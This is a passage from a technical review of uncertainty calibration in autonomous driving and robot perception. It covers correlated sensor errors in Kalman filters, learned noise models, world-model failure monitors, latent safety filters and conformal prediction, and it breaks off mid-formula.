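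In practice the correlation usually fades as frames get further apart. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring frames and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, 100 readings are worth about six independent ones. Waiting therefore helps, but collecting 100 readings takes ten seconds.

The trackers that Osterburg and colleagues tested on nuScenes probably have this problem. For one version, they computed R from the detector's actual errors and Q from how far real objects departed from constant velocity, using the same recordings as in the test. The variances should have been about right, yet the NEES averaged 43 instead of 9. Errors that persist between frames would explain this, and so would detections matched to the wrong object, but the study did not separate the two causes. Heavy-tailed errors alone would not explain it, because the mean squared error of a linear filter depends only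 on the variances of the noise.

Rabiee and Biswas point out that formulas for variance assume perfect matching, so they ignore wrong matches and give only a weak lower bound on the real uncertainty.

A tracker can also score well while hardly combining frames. Poly-MOT, for years a leader in the nuScenes tracking challenge, uses such a high Q and low R that each update nearly replaces the old estimate with the new reading. In tests by Osterburg and colleagues, its velocity error was 1.25 m/s, compared with about 0.26 m/s for their better-calibrated version, but its tracking accuracy was less than a point lower.

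Engineers can limit double counting by raising R, skipping frames or setting a minimum for P. *ModTrack* adds an error term of 0.17 to 0.32 metres, depending on the dataset, to account for errors in sensor alignment and the platform's own position, and sets a minimum for its covariance. A more ambitious approach is to treat the shared error as an unknown offset and have the filter estimate it along with the distance. This works only if something, such as a second sensor without the same fault, distinguishes the offset from a real change in distance.

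### Filters that learn their noise

Choosing Q and R by hand is tedious, so from the mid-2010s researchers began to learn them from data. A differentiable filter keeps the predict and update equations, and still represents uncertainty explicitly in P, but gets Q and R from trained parameters or neural networks. Because every step is differentiable, training can adjust these parameters or networks according to the error of the estimate after many frames.

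Kloss, Martius and Bohg (2020), in *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter*, first tested this on simulated images of a red disc that other discs could hide. When the filter learned a single R for all images, the standard deviation was 25.4 and the images had little effect on its estimates. When a network set R separately for each image, the standard deviation ranged from 0.9 with the disc in full view to 29.3 with the disc hidden, and the tracking error fell from 16.2 to 8.8.

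Their experiment on KITTI, a set of real drives, comes closest to comparing single-frame uncertainty with sequence uncertainty. The filters had to track a car's own position over 100 camera frames. The motion model and the network that read the images stayed the same, and only the source of the noise values changed. These are the results for a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear motion, with lower values better in both columns:

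| Source of Q and R | Tracking error | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand from average model errors | 9.67 | 304 |
| Learned separately, before filtering | 9.65 | 140 |
| Learned through the filter, on 25-frame sequences | 9.70 | 40 |

Tracking error hardly changed, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no benefit. The first two filters were overconfident even though their noise values came from measured or learned errors, which is what double counting produces. Training through the filter applies the loss to the accumulated estimate, so it can presumably compensate for persistent errors by raising the stated noise.

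The training loss also matters. Filters trained only on squared error tracked the disc best, but they overestimated Q and had much worse log scores. Kloss and colleagues therefore generally recommend training on the log score.

Learned noise can still fail under distribution shift. One of the eleven KITTI drives is on a highway, at far higher speeds than the rest. Kloss and colleagues published averages with and without this drive, so its individual result can be calculated. After training on the other ten drives, the filter's tracking error on the highway was about seven times its usual value, and its log score was about 3,100 instead of 62. If the stated standard deviations had also grown sevenfold, the log score would have risen by only about ten points. Instead, they stayed close to the values the filter had learned in slower traffic.

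Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion with Differentiable Filters*, extended the idea to several sensors. Their robot arm pushed objects and opened doors, using camera images, a force sensor and the position of the arm. To imitate a failing camera, they blacked out 40% or 80% of the images at random in simulation. Filters that estimated each sensor's reliability from its own data alone were erratic. One did worse with no blackouts than with 40%, and another had an average error of 11 centimetres on real pushing data. Models that used all the sensors to estimate the reliability of each one kept the error below 2.5 centimetres on the same data. One of these models gave more weight to the force sensor and arm position when the arm touched the object, and more to the camera when it lost contact.

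That model's fused covariance is a weighted average of the separate ones, so, as with covariance intersection, combining two filters with equal variances does not lower the reported variance. But Lee and colleagues measured only the error of the estimates, so their results do not show whether the reported variances were right.

The more recent *CalibTrack* (2026), which learns a separate R for each detection when tracking pedestrians with several cameras, does check its variances. It uses NEES and the share of true positions that fall within two standard deviations, which should be 86.5% in two dimensions. In adverse conditions, a simple rule that scaled the variance by detector confidence came closest to the right coverage on one dataset, but its NEES was far too high, evidently because a few errors were much larger than the variance allowed. Even when R is learned, better calibration can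 come with less accurate tracking. One training variant brought both measures closer to their targets but tracked less well than the full method.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one frame to the next, and training determines what the list retains. The network outputs no variance unless engineers add one. Kloss and colleagues compared their filters with an LSTM, a common recurrent design, trained to output a mean and a covariance. On the simulated disc, a large LSTM came close to the filters. On KITTI, its tracking error was twice as large, and its log score was 1,765 against 62 for the Kalman filter. On a robot pushing task, the LSTM's position error was 8.8 millimetres against 3.5, but its stated uncertainty largely reflected the larger error, and the log scores were almost equal (35 and 34).

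KalmanNet is a hybrid that keeps the Kalman filter's equations for the estimate but has a recurrent network supply the gain K. It therefore no longer computes P. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, restored the covariance in a version for cars:

P_t = A_t + B_t, with B_t = C_t C_tᵀ

A_t carries the previous covariance forward using the known motion model and the gain. B_t is the contribution of new noise, and the network outputs C_t, which guarantees that no variance is negative. Training applies the log score to both the error of the estimate and the gap between each reading and its prediction. The researchers added these terms only after eight rounds of training, so that the covariance would not dominate before the position estimates were reasonable.

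Lidar, camera and radar each have their own network modules, which learn that sensor's noise. The system predicts forward to each sensor's time stamp and updates with the available sensors one after another, so a missing sensor means one fewer update.

On nuScenes, 60% of the system's NEES values for position fell within the range that should contain 90%. The figures for two conventional filters, which the researchers had not tuned intensively, were 37% and 34%. After the researchers discarded the highest 5% of values, the new system's median NEES was 0.44 and its mean was 4.5. Correct variances would give about 1.3 and 1.7. Most of the system's uncertainty estimates were therefore too wide, and a minority were far too narrow. A planner using these estimates would brake too cautiously in most cases and too late in the rest.

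The results on a second dataset, View-of-Delft, were mixed. In a simpler version of the network, 77% of the values fell in the range, compared with 59% in the full system. The researchers used the true boxes to pick out the lidar and radar points belonging to each object, which removed most of the wrong matches that a tracker would face on the road.

### Stacked frames and transformers

A network can also use past readings by taking in several frames at once. *LaserFlow* (Meyer, Charland and colleagues, 2020) gives a network the last five lidar sweeps, corrected for the car's own motion. For each object, the network predicts the corners of its bounding box now and at half-second steps up to three seconds ahead. It expresses the uncertainty of each prediction as the width of a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

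Training compares the predicted distribution with a narrow one around the labelled position. Early in training, the researchers widened the label's distribution for later moments so that the network learned the near future first. Removing the uncertainty output raised the average error three seconds ahead from 99 to 111 centimetres. Plots of expected against observed errors showed good calibration for both the present and the future. But the same network was not run on a single sweep, so the results do not show whether the other four sweeps improved calibration. The researchers also did not test late or missing sweeps.

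A network trained this way can avoid double counting within its own input because it learns how large the final error tends to be, however correlated the sweeps are. A Kalman filter that then combines the network's successive outputs can still double count, because neighbouring outputs share four of their five sweeps.

Transformers can keep a separate memory for each object. The network represents each candidate object as a query, a learned vector. After each frame, it passes the queries of detected objects to the next frame and updates them with information from the new sensor features. The network has fewer features to use when a sensor is missing, and it must correct for motion when a reading arrives late.

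In the usual design, a query's only measure of uncertainty is its class score. Training rewards correct classes and boxes over short clips, but it does not require the score to reflect how much independent evidence the query combines. Engineers can add a variance output trained on the log score, as they can for a single frame.

### State-space models

State-space models update their memory with an equation that resembles the Kalman filter's prediction step:

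h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

Here x_t is the new input and h_t is the memory. In Mamba, a recent design, the input influences how much the memory keeps and how much it takes in. The memory has no covariance, so any uncertainty estimate has to come from a separate output.

*MambaFusion* applies this to eight-frame clips from cameras and lidar. Its memory covers a grid of 40,000 cells around the car, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells. Full attention between cells, which some transformers use, would make computing time grow with the square of that number.

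For each cell, the network outputs a variance for the camera and another for the lidar, and it uses them as inverse-variance weights. The training loss for these variances is

|ln σ²_camera| + |ln σ²_lidar|

This is lowest when both variances equal 1, whatever the actual errors are. The detection losses also influence the variances, but only through the fusion weights. Doubling both variances leaves those weights practically unchanged, so nothing in training makes the variances' absolute size match any error. The variances may indicate which sensor is better in a given cell, but not by how many metres either might be wrong.

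The paper describes the system's confidence as calibrated but measures only accuracy. During training, the researchers randomly removed one sensor's data 15% of the time to prepare the network for sensor failures. The system kept 85% of its average precision without camera data and 67% without lidar data. Simulated fog lowered average precision from 74.9 to 66.5. Errors in motion compensation, the correction for the car's own movement, lowered it to 51.0. A system that combines frames needs an accurate estimate of how the car moved between them.

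### Flicker as a sign of error

*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, defines detector flicker as a brief miss of an object that remains visible. The system keeps a confirmed object on its list through at most two consecutive misses, while the object's uncertainty continues to grow. Longer limits of five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the list. A tracker that tolerates nine misses, as in the stopped-car scenario, risks keeping outdated boxes to avoid losing a real vehicle.

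Filling in missed detections gives the planner a steadier object list, but it also hides when detection has worsened. A monitor can catch this by counting misses. Suppose a detector finds a vehicle in 99% of frames in clear air and 70% in fog, with independent misses, and the monitor raises an alarm after two or more misses in a one-second window of ten frames. It will raise an alarm in 85% of windows in fog and 0.4% in clear air. With ten vehicles in view, the clear-air rate produces about 150 false alarms an hour, so the monitor would need to combine evidence from several objects before braking.

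*TRIM* (2026) classes checks for disagreement over time as inconsistency-based monitors, along with checks for disagreement between sensors or between detectors. It notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost. Comparing frames over time needs no extra hardware.

But comparing frames reveals only the part of the error that changes. If two readings each have an error of standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, their difference has a variance of

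2σ²(1 − ρ)

With σ = 1 metre, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 metre at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.14 metres at ρ = 0.99. The most persistent errors therefore produce the least flicker, and a filter also underestimates them the most. A vehicle that the detector misses in every frame produces no flicker.

Filters that estimate their noise while driving have the same weakness. One of the conventional filters in Mehrfard and colleagues' comparison derives R from the gaps between its readings and predictions. If the errors persist, the gaps and R both stay small. This may partly explain why the filter's average NEES for position on nuScenes was about 1,200, even excluding the highest 5% of values.

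Training a network to give steady outputs can make flicker even less informative. *MambaFusion* learns to predict its own features for the next frame, with a penalty for the difference between the predicted and actual features. This raised its accuracy by nearly two points, but a network can also reduce such a penalty by making the same error in every frame. World models reduce a similar prediction error during training and also use it as a warning.

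A persistent error can become visible when the viewpoint changes or another sensor measures the same object. For example, a reading from 20 metres away may show that the distance estimated at 60 metres was too long. By then it is too late to brake, but the robot can store the earlier sensor data together with the error. Rabiee and Biswas train their error predictor on such examples so that when similar data arrive, it can warn the robot while the object is still far away.

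## Using failed predictions as a warning

A world model is a network that predicts a robot's next sensor readings. If engineers train one only on runs that went well, its predictions should be good in routine conditions and poor when something unusual happens. A monitor can therefore treat poor predictions as a warning, without anyone having to list the possible failures in advance. However, a poor prediction is a sign that something unexpected happened, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

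### One scoring step

An encoder compresses the camera images, often together with joint positions and motor commands, into an internal state z, a list of numbers much shorter than the images. From recent states and actions, the model predicts a normal distribution for each of the n numbers in the next state, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The monitor can then compute either of two scores:

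uncertainty = (1/n) Σ_i σ_i

prediction error = (1/n) Σ_i (z_i − μ_i)²

The uncertainty score is available at once, while the prediction error has to wait for the next frame. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a third option, the standardised residual, which is the error divided by σ. With invented values, and the same σ and gap for every number in the state, the three compare as follows:

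| Situation | σ | Gap | Uncertainty | Prediction error | Gap / σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Unsure and wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Unsure but right by luck | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 |

The uncertainty score misses the confident error, the prediction error misses the lucky guess, and the ratio flags only the confident error.

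To set a threshold, engineers take the highest score from each held-out normal run and choose, say, the 85th percentile of these scores. About 15% of later normal runs should then raise a false alarm, if they resemble the held-out ones.

### A two-armed robot handling cables

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built such a monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, and the main failure was dropping a cable. The monitor used images from the gripper cameras, 52 measurements of the robot's state and 41 motor and gripper commands. A pretrained video encoder from NVIDIA compressed the images, so the researchers had to train only about 570,000 parameters.

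They used 83 normal runs for training and validation. Another 14 normal runs supplied seven for setting the threshold and seven for testing, alongside nine failed runs. They repeated the test with 32 random splits of the normal runs and averaged the results. The closest rival was a density score that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, with about 10 million parameters. These are the shares of runs that each score classified correctly:

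| Score | Normal runs | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Density score | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| World model, prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Autoencoder, distance to nearest normal state | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Distance to cluster centre | 66.9% | 34.4% | 48.6% |
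| Smoothness of motion | 64.7% | 25.3% | 42.6% |
| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

The uncertainty score gave a false alarm on about 12% of normal runs. Ward and colleagues suggest that the score outperformed the prediction error because a prediction can match by chance even in an unfamiliar situation.

The world model clearly beats the simpler methods, but its lead over the density score is only weak evidence that it is better. With nine failed runs, that lead of 3.8 percentage points amounts to about a third of one run. The threshold was set from seven normal runs, so it depends almost entirely on the one or two that scored highest. This helps explain why accuracy on normal runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits. Since an alarm at any moment counted as a detection, the 95.1% figure doesn't show how often the alarm came before the cable fell.

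The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They changed the block's colour or reduced its friction, and scores were generally higher after every change. On the cable data, the world-model scores were the slowest to compute, but an H100, a data-centre graphics card, could still compute more than nine per second.

### A robot that reads gauges

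In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained two world models for a four-legged robot that reads gauges with a movable zoom camera. One learned from successful clips and the other from known failures, such as a half-hidden gauge or a poor viewing angle. The monitor labels a clip a success if only the failure model predicts it poorly, a known failure if only the success model does, and unfamiliar if both do.

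The ten-second clips came from an office and an industrial site. Each model learned from 14 clips, with six more for validation. The researchers set the thresholds on 45 successes and 37 failures, and tested on 45 successes, 37 failures and 53 unfamiliar clips with glare, shadow or blur. (These numbers add up to 257, though the paper gives a total of 290.) They compared seven scores and judged the prediction error in the internal state the most reliable. Its results depended heavily on the threshold:

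| Threshold percentile | Successes correct | Known failures correct | Unfamiliar clips correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 of 45 | 34 of 37 | 48 of 53 |
| 95 | 34 of 45 | 33 of 37 | 41 of 53 |
| 100 | 4 of 45 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 53 |

Raising the threshold worsened results for all three classes, because even a success must score above the threshold on the failure model to be classified correctly. At the 100th percentile, the threshold is the highest surprise score in the calibration set. None of the 53 unfamiliar clips exceeded it on the success model, so at least one successful calibration clip scored as high as any of them.

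Reconstruction error, which compares pixels instead of internal states, correctly classified fewer than half of the clips in each class at the 90th percentile. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the calibration states, appeared to do best, correctly classifying 100% of unfamiliar clips and 90% of the others. But Ho and colleagues warn that it overfits the calibration data. The 90% figure is also odd, since 90% of 37 clips is not a whole number.

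At the 95th percentile, judgments based on prediction error came an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer's. In the live test, however, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer and the images were sent over a network. The scoring was almost instant. The robot zoomed in and tried again when an image was unfamiliar, and put known failures on a list to revisit.

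### Detecting failure without predicting the next frame

Xu and colleagues also learn only from successes, but their best method measures how unfamiliar an observation is instead of predicting the next frame. A network learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations land farther from zero than familiar ones, so the squared distance from zero serves as the score. The threshold varies during a task, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be abnormal while it waits.

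Nine scores were tested on robots that had learned tasks from human demonstrations. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer would not know in advance which score would be best. The density score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, while a competing method that had to generate 256 possible action sequences took 1.45 seconds.

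The researchers acknowledge that their scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the images. The scores also used only two steps of history. A world model can use a longer history, though the cable robot results suggest the benefit is modest.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A latent safety filter uses a world model to check actions before the robot carries them out. A classifier assigns each internal state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter computes

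V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z′ is the state the model predicts after action a. V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If a proposed action leads to a state with V near or below zero, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

A safety filter that relies on a world model's predictions fails if those predictions are wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe spot outside, so the filter would have approved the action.

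Their remedy is to lower the margin when an ensemble of small networks disagrees about the next state:

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold from held-out data, and κ is a positive constant. With ℓ = 0.8, κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.7, the new margin is −0.2, so the filter treats the state as a failure even though the classifier labels it safe.

In a separate test with the car, this filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. A version that measured only how unusual the predicted state looked recognised 56%, because a wrong prediction can look perfectly ordinary. The researchers then ran 1,000 trials in which a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

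| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only, avoids the unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures and high model uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Avoids known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Avoiding unfamiliar situations worked much better when combined with examples of known failures. Adding data uncertainty to the score prevented a few more failures, but left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. Seo and colleagues state that their filter provides no guarantees for the system as a whole. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that there are no outside disturbances, and the world model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

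### Reading a specific risk from the internal state

A monitor can also learn to recognise particular risks. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, did this for driving situations that are hard to express as geometric rules, such as a stopped school bus, an approaching ambulance or a temporary construction layout. A large vision-language model labelled every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or risky. A small classifier then learned to reproduce these labels from the internal state of a world model that received images from four cameras. At run time, the system adds up the classifier's margins g over 50 predicted frames, or five seconds:

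V = Σ_k γ^k g(z_(t+k))

where γ is at most 1 and gives later frames less weight. A negative V counts as risky.

The monitor detected 99.8% of risky events, on average 2.5 seconds before their annotated start, and took 9.4 milliseconds per frame. In 30 minutes of normal driving, it raised a false alarm on 8.29% of frames. Requiring a clear change in the score before switching between "safe" and "risky" cut this to 0.98%, which is still about 180 frames. About 60% of the frames in the main test clips were risky, so an early alarm there was seldom wrong. Summing the margins is also a questionable choice for safety. If γ is 1, 46 frames with a margin of +1 outweigh five with a margin of −5, whereas a latent safety filter takes the minimum, which would be −5. All the tests were in simulation, and Cheng and colleagues leave the car's response to future work.

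*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a monitor to predict collisions directly, then generates new simulated drives that resemble those the monitor got wrong. The monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. Predicting collisions directly avoids confusing surprise with danger, but it requires training examples of dangerous situations.

### Changing the rule after training

A trained classifier has a fixed definition of danger, but what counts as dangerous may change with the job. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define danger with a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as objects lying in one corner of a table. Its safety filter keeps the robot away from internal states that resemble the picture. In a simulated driving task, the filter kept the car safe in 92.4% of trials, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed rule. The figure fell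 to 83.6% when the filter compared raw internal states, without a layer trained to focus on the relevant features. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model's training data included the pictured situation, so a user can't specify an entirely new hazard.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules instead. Its network estimates basic quantities from images, such as the smallest clearance over the last five frames. The monitor can then evaluate any rule that joins these quantities with "and" or "or" by taking only minima and maxima. For "clear in front and clear on the left", the result is the smaller of the two clearances. If the network's estimates are safe lower bounds, so is the result, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the network.

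On Waymo driving data, the bounds held at least 90% of the time, as designed. But for one safety-critical rule, which the traffic obeyed 96% of the time, the monitor certified 32% of the violations as safe. Because violations were rare, these errors hardly affected the overall rate. The images were bird's-eye drawings made from recorded positions, so the test left out most of the difficulty of perception.

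### Surprise without danger

In the gauge study, clips with unfamiliar faults were less dangerous than clips with familiar ones. Glare, which was unfamiliar, prevented a reading, so the robot reported nothing. A familiar fault such as a poor viewing angle could produce a wrong reading that hid a pressure problem.

Xu and colleagues tested a robot on a green towel after training it with white and grey ones, and in another test crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most methods flagged many of the successful runs, in some cases nearly all. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs from the changed setting helped. The researchers argue that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. That may be true, but an operator can't use a monitor that flags every run.

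The cable robot's uncertainty rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues also expect false alarms from trivial changes such as a different background colour. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a world model that distinguished approaches with an unexpected docked spacecraft from normal ones with 98% accuracy over 45 approaches. The model detected novelty very well, but this does not show that it can detect hazards, because a docked spacecraft is a hazard only if it is in the way.

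### Danger without surprise

A stopped vehicle on a clear road is easy to predict because it only gets a little larger in each frame, so a world model can predict every frame correctly until the crash. The cable robot's score rose before the cable fell, but the score returned to normal once the cable was out of view, even though the cable was still on the floor.

Some hazards are hard to distinguish from safe situations even using the model's internal states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divided a planner's internal states into cells and found that almost every safe action shared a cell with a hazard. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, fewer than half did. At the same rate of missed hazards, a filter using that encoder refused about half as many safe actions.

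Failed predictions will probably also miss slow drift. If a camera tilts by one degree over an hour, the change per frame is about 0.00003 degrees, and a model that predicts each frame from the last few will show almost no extra error. The uncertainty score might still rise once the view no longer resembles the training data. Neither the cable study nor the gauge study tested gradual drift, though both warn that changing conditions can make a threshold wrong. Updating the threshold from recent runs would help with harmless changes, but it could also make a worsening fault look normal.

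The most worrying case is a model that confidently fills in what it can't detect. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With a camera and a thermal sensor, the safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the camera alone, it left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. With touch sensing added, the model made that mistake only once.

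A stricter threshold reduced spills to 14% for both models, but the camera-only robot then poured from a harmless empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch. Calibration made the camera-only robot safer mainly by making it refuse to pour in most trials. For the wax, training the model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones restored the lift rate to 100%, although the robot lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at varying temperatures.

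More realistic predictions don't solve this. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that models with visually striking output still generate false content when conditions change. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence for each part of the image, but with a short history the model may fail to retain which parts were uncertain. On a foggy motorway, a world model could predict an empty road behind the fog with low σ. The next grey frame would match that prediction, so neither the uncertainty nor the prediction error would rise.

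In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), a simulated car rejects sensor readings that are too surprising under its world model, which keeps it driving steadily when a sensor fails. But a stopped vehicle emerging from fog also produces surprising readings, and a car that rejects them will keep driving toward the vehicle.

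## Correcting the estimate against held-out data

If a detector is right on only 75% of the boxes to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, engineers can correct its confidence scores after training. They run the trained network on labelled recordings that it did not train on, compare its confidence with how often it was right, and adjust later scores to match. The network stays unchanged, so the correction adds almost no computation at run time. But it works only if driving conditions resemble those in the recordings.

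### Rescaling confidences and variances

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced, corrects every confidence with a single number T. A detector computes a raw score ℓ for each box and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by T first:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ/T))

A T above 1 pulls all confidences towards 0.5. As *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes, engineers pick the T that gives the best log score on the held-out data.

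Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with the share of held-out boxes at that level that were right. A higher stated confidence may never get a lower corrected one, so the method merges neighbouring groups wherever the shares break this rule. Here is an invented detector with 100 held-out boxes at each level:

| Stated confidence | Boxes that were right | After temperature scaling (T = 2) | After isotonic regression |
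|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The best T is about 2. It corrects the confidence of boxes at 0.9 but raises that of boxes at 0.3, which were already overconfident, because dividing by T can't lower confidences both above and below 0.5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy falls only from 0.14 to 0.10. Isotonic regression closes the gap completely, but only because it sets the confidences to the accuracy measured on these same 400 boxes. It is also far more flexible than temperature scaling, so it can fit noise. For the lidar detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested, temperature scaling fitted one number and isotonic regression fitted 330.

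Engineers can rescale predicted variances in the same way. Under the log score, the best single factor is the average squared standardised residual on the held-out boxes. If that average is 4, they multiply every variance by 4, which doubles every σ. But if the overall average of 4 comes from an average of 1 on half of the boxes and 7 on the other half, the corrected σ is twice as wide as it should be for the first half and still 24% too narrow for the second.

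### Intervals with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction produces an interval directly from held-out errors:

1. Run the trained detector on n labelled examples that it did not train on, and compute the error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For an allowed miss rate α, take error number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. At run time, report the predicted value plus or minus that error.

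With 99 held-out errors and a 10% allowed miss rate, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 metres and the detector places the stopped vehicle at 62 metres, the interval runs from 59 to 65 metres. The guarantee is

P(true value inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds for any network and any distribution of errors. It does assume exchangeability, which means that the held-out examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

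The interval is infinite if k exceeds n, so lower miss rates need more held-out errors: at least 9 for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The 90% coverage is an average over all the held-out sets that engineers might have collected. With 99 errors, the true coverage of any one threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

In its basic form, the method gives every vehicle an interval of the same width. If engineers divide each error by the network's σ before sorting, and multiply back by σ at run time, the interval widens where the network predicts a larger σ.

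Engineers can apply the same rule to alarms. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated 50 manoeuvres in which an aircraft exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration. They took one observation from each, 0.25 seconds before the failure, and used these to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would miss at most a chosen share of failures. In tests on 500 further manoeuvres, the miss rate stayed at or below that share. Exchangeability holds because each simulated flight has its own randomly drawn aircraft parameters and contributes one observation. The guarantee covers a real aircraft only if its parameters could have been drawn from the same distribution.

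### Why driving breaks the assumption

Errors persist from frame to frame, so held-out frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive. Suppose the held-out set has 100,000 frames from 50 drives, and misses in any two frames of the same drive have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for averaging correlated errors shows that the 2,000 frames from each drive carry about as much information as 10 independent frames, so the whole set is equivalent to about 500 independent frames. Taking one frame per drive, as Feldman and colleagues did with flights, would restore exchangeability between drives, but it would leave only 50 errors, which are too few for a 1% miss rate.

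Correlation also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose the engineers test their 90% intervals on ten more drives and find 85% coverage. If all frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points and the intervals would clearly be too narrow. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives a standard error that accounts for correlation. The method splits the calibration series into blocks, measures how much coverage varies from block to block, and scales the result to the lengths of the calibration and test series. For driving data, whole drives are the natural blocks.

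*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage stays approximately right despite dependence between frames, provided that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that the dependence fades as frames get further apart. An earlier bound put the loss of coverage on the order of √(t/n), where n is the number of frames and t is roughly the number of frames before the past stops mattering. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) reports observed losses closer to t/n. With 100,000 frames and a t of one minute (600 frames), and ignoring constants, √(t/n) gives a loss of about 8 percentage points and t/n gives 0.6.

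However, driving data is not stationary. Weather changes within seconds, a car may move to a city with different vehicles, and a software update can change the detector's errors overnight. After an update, engineers can run the new version on the old recordings. For weather, they can give foggy examples more weight when fog becomes more common. But *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that reweighting requires an accurate estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. Reweighting also requires the relation between sensor readings and true values to stay the same.

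### A correction that depends on the input

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that had shifted away from the training data. Standard correction after training performed poorly, while some methods that average over several models performed well. Temperature scaling's poor performance is unsurprising, because it applies the same T to clear and foggy frames.

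In Query2Uncertainty (May 2026), Beemelmanns and colleagues let the correction change with the feature density of each candidate object, their measure of how familiar the object is. They estimate this density with a normalising flow, a network that turns features into normally distributed noise through reversible steps, so software can compute the density of the original features exactly. If d is the number of standard deviations by which the log density differs from its average on held-out data, the temperature becomes

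T(d) = T · [1 + γ · tanh(s · d)]

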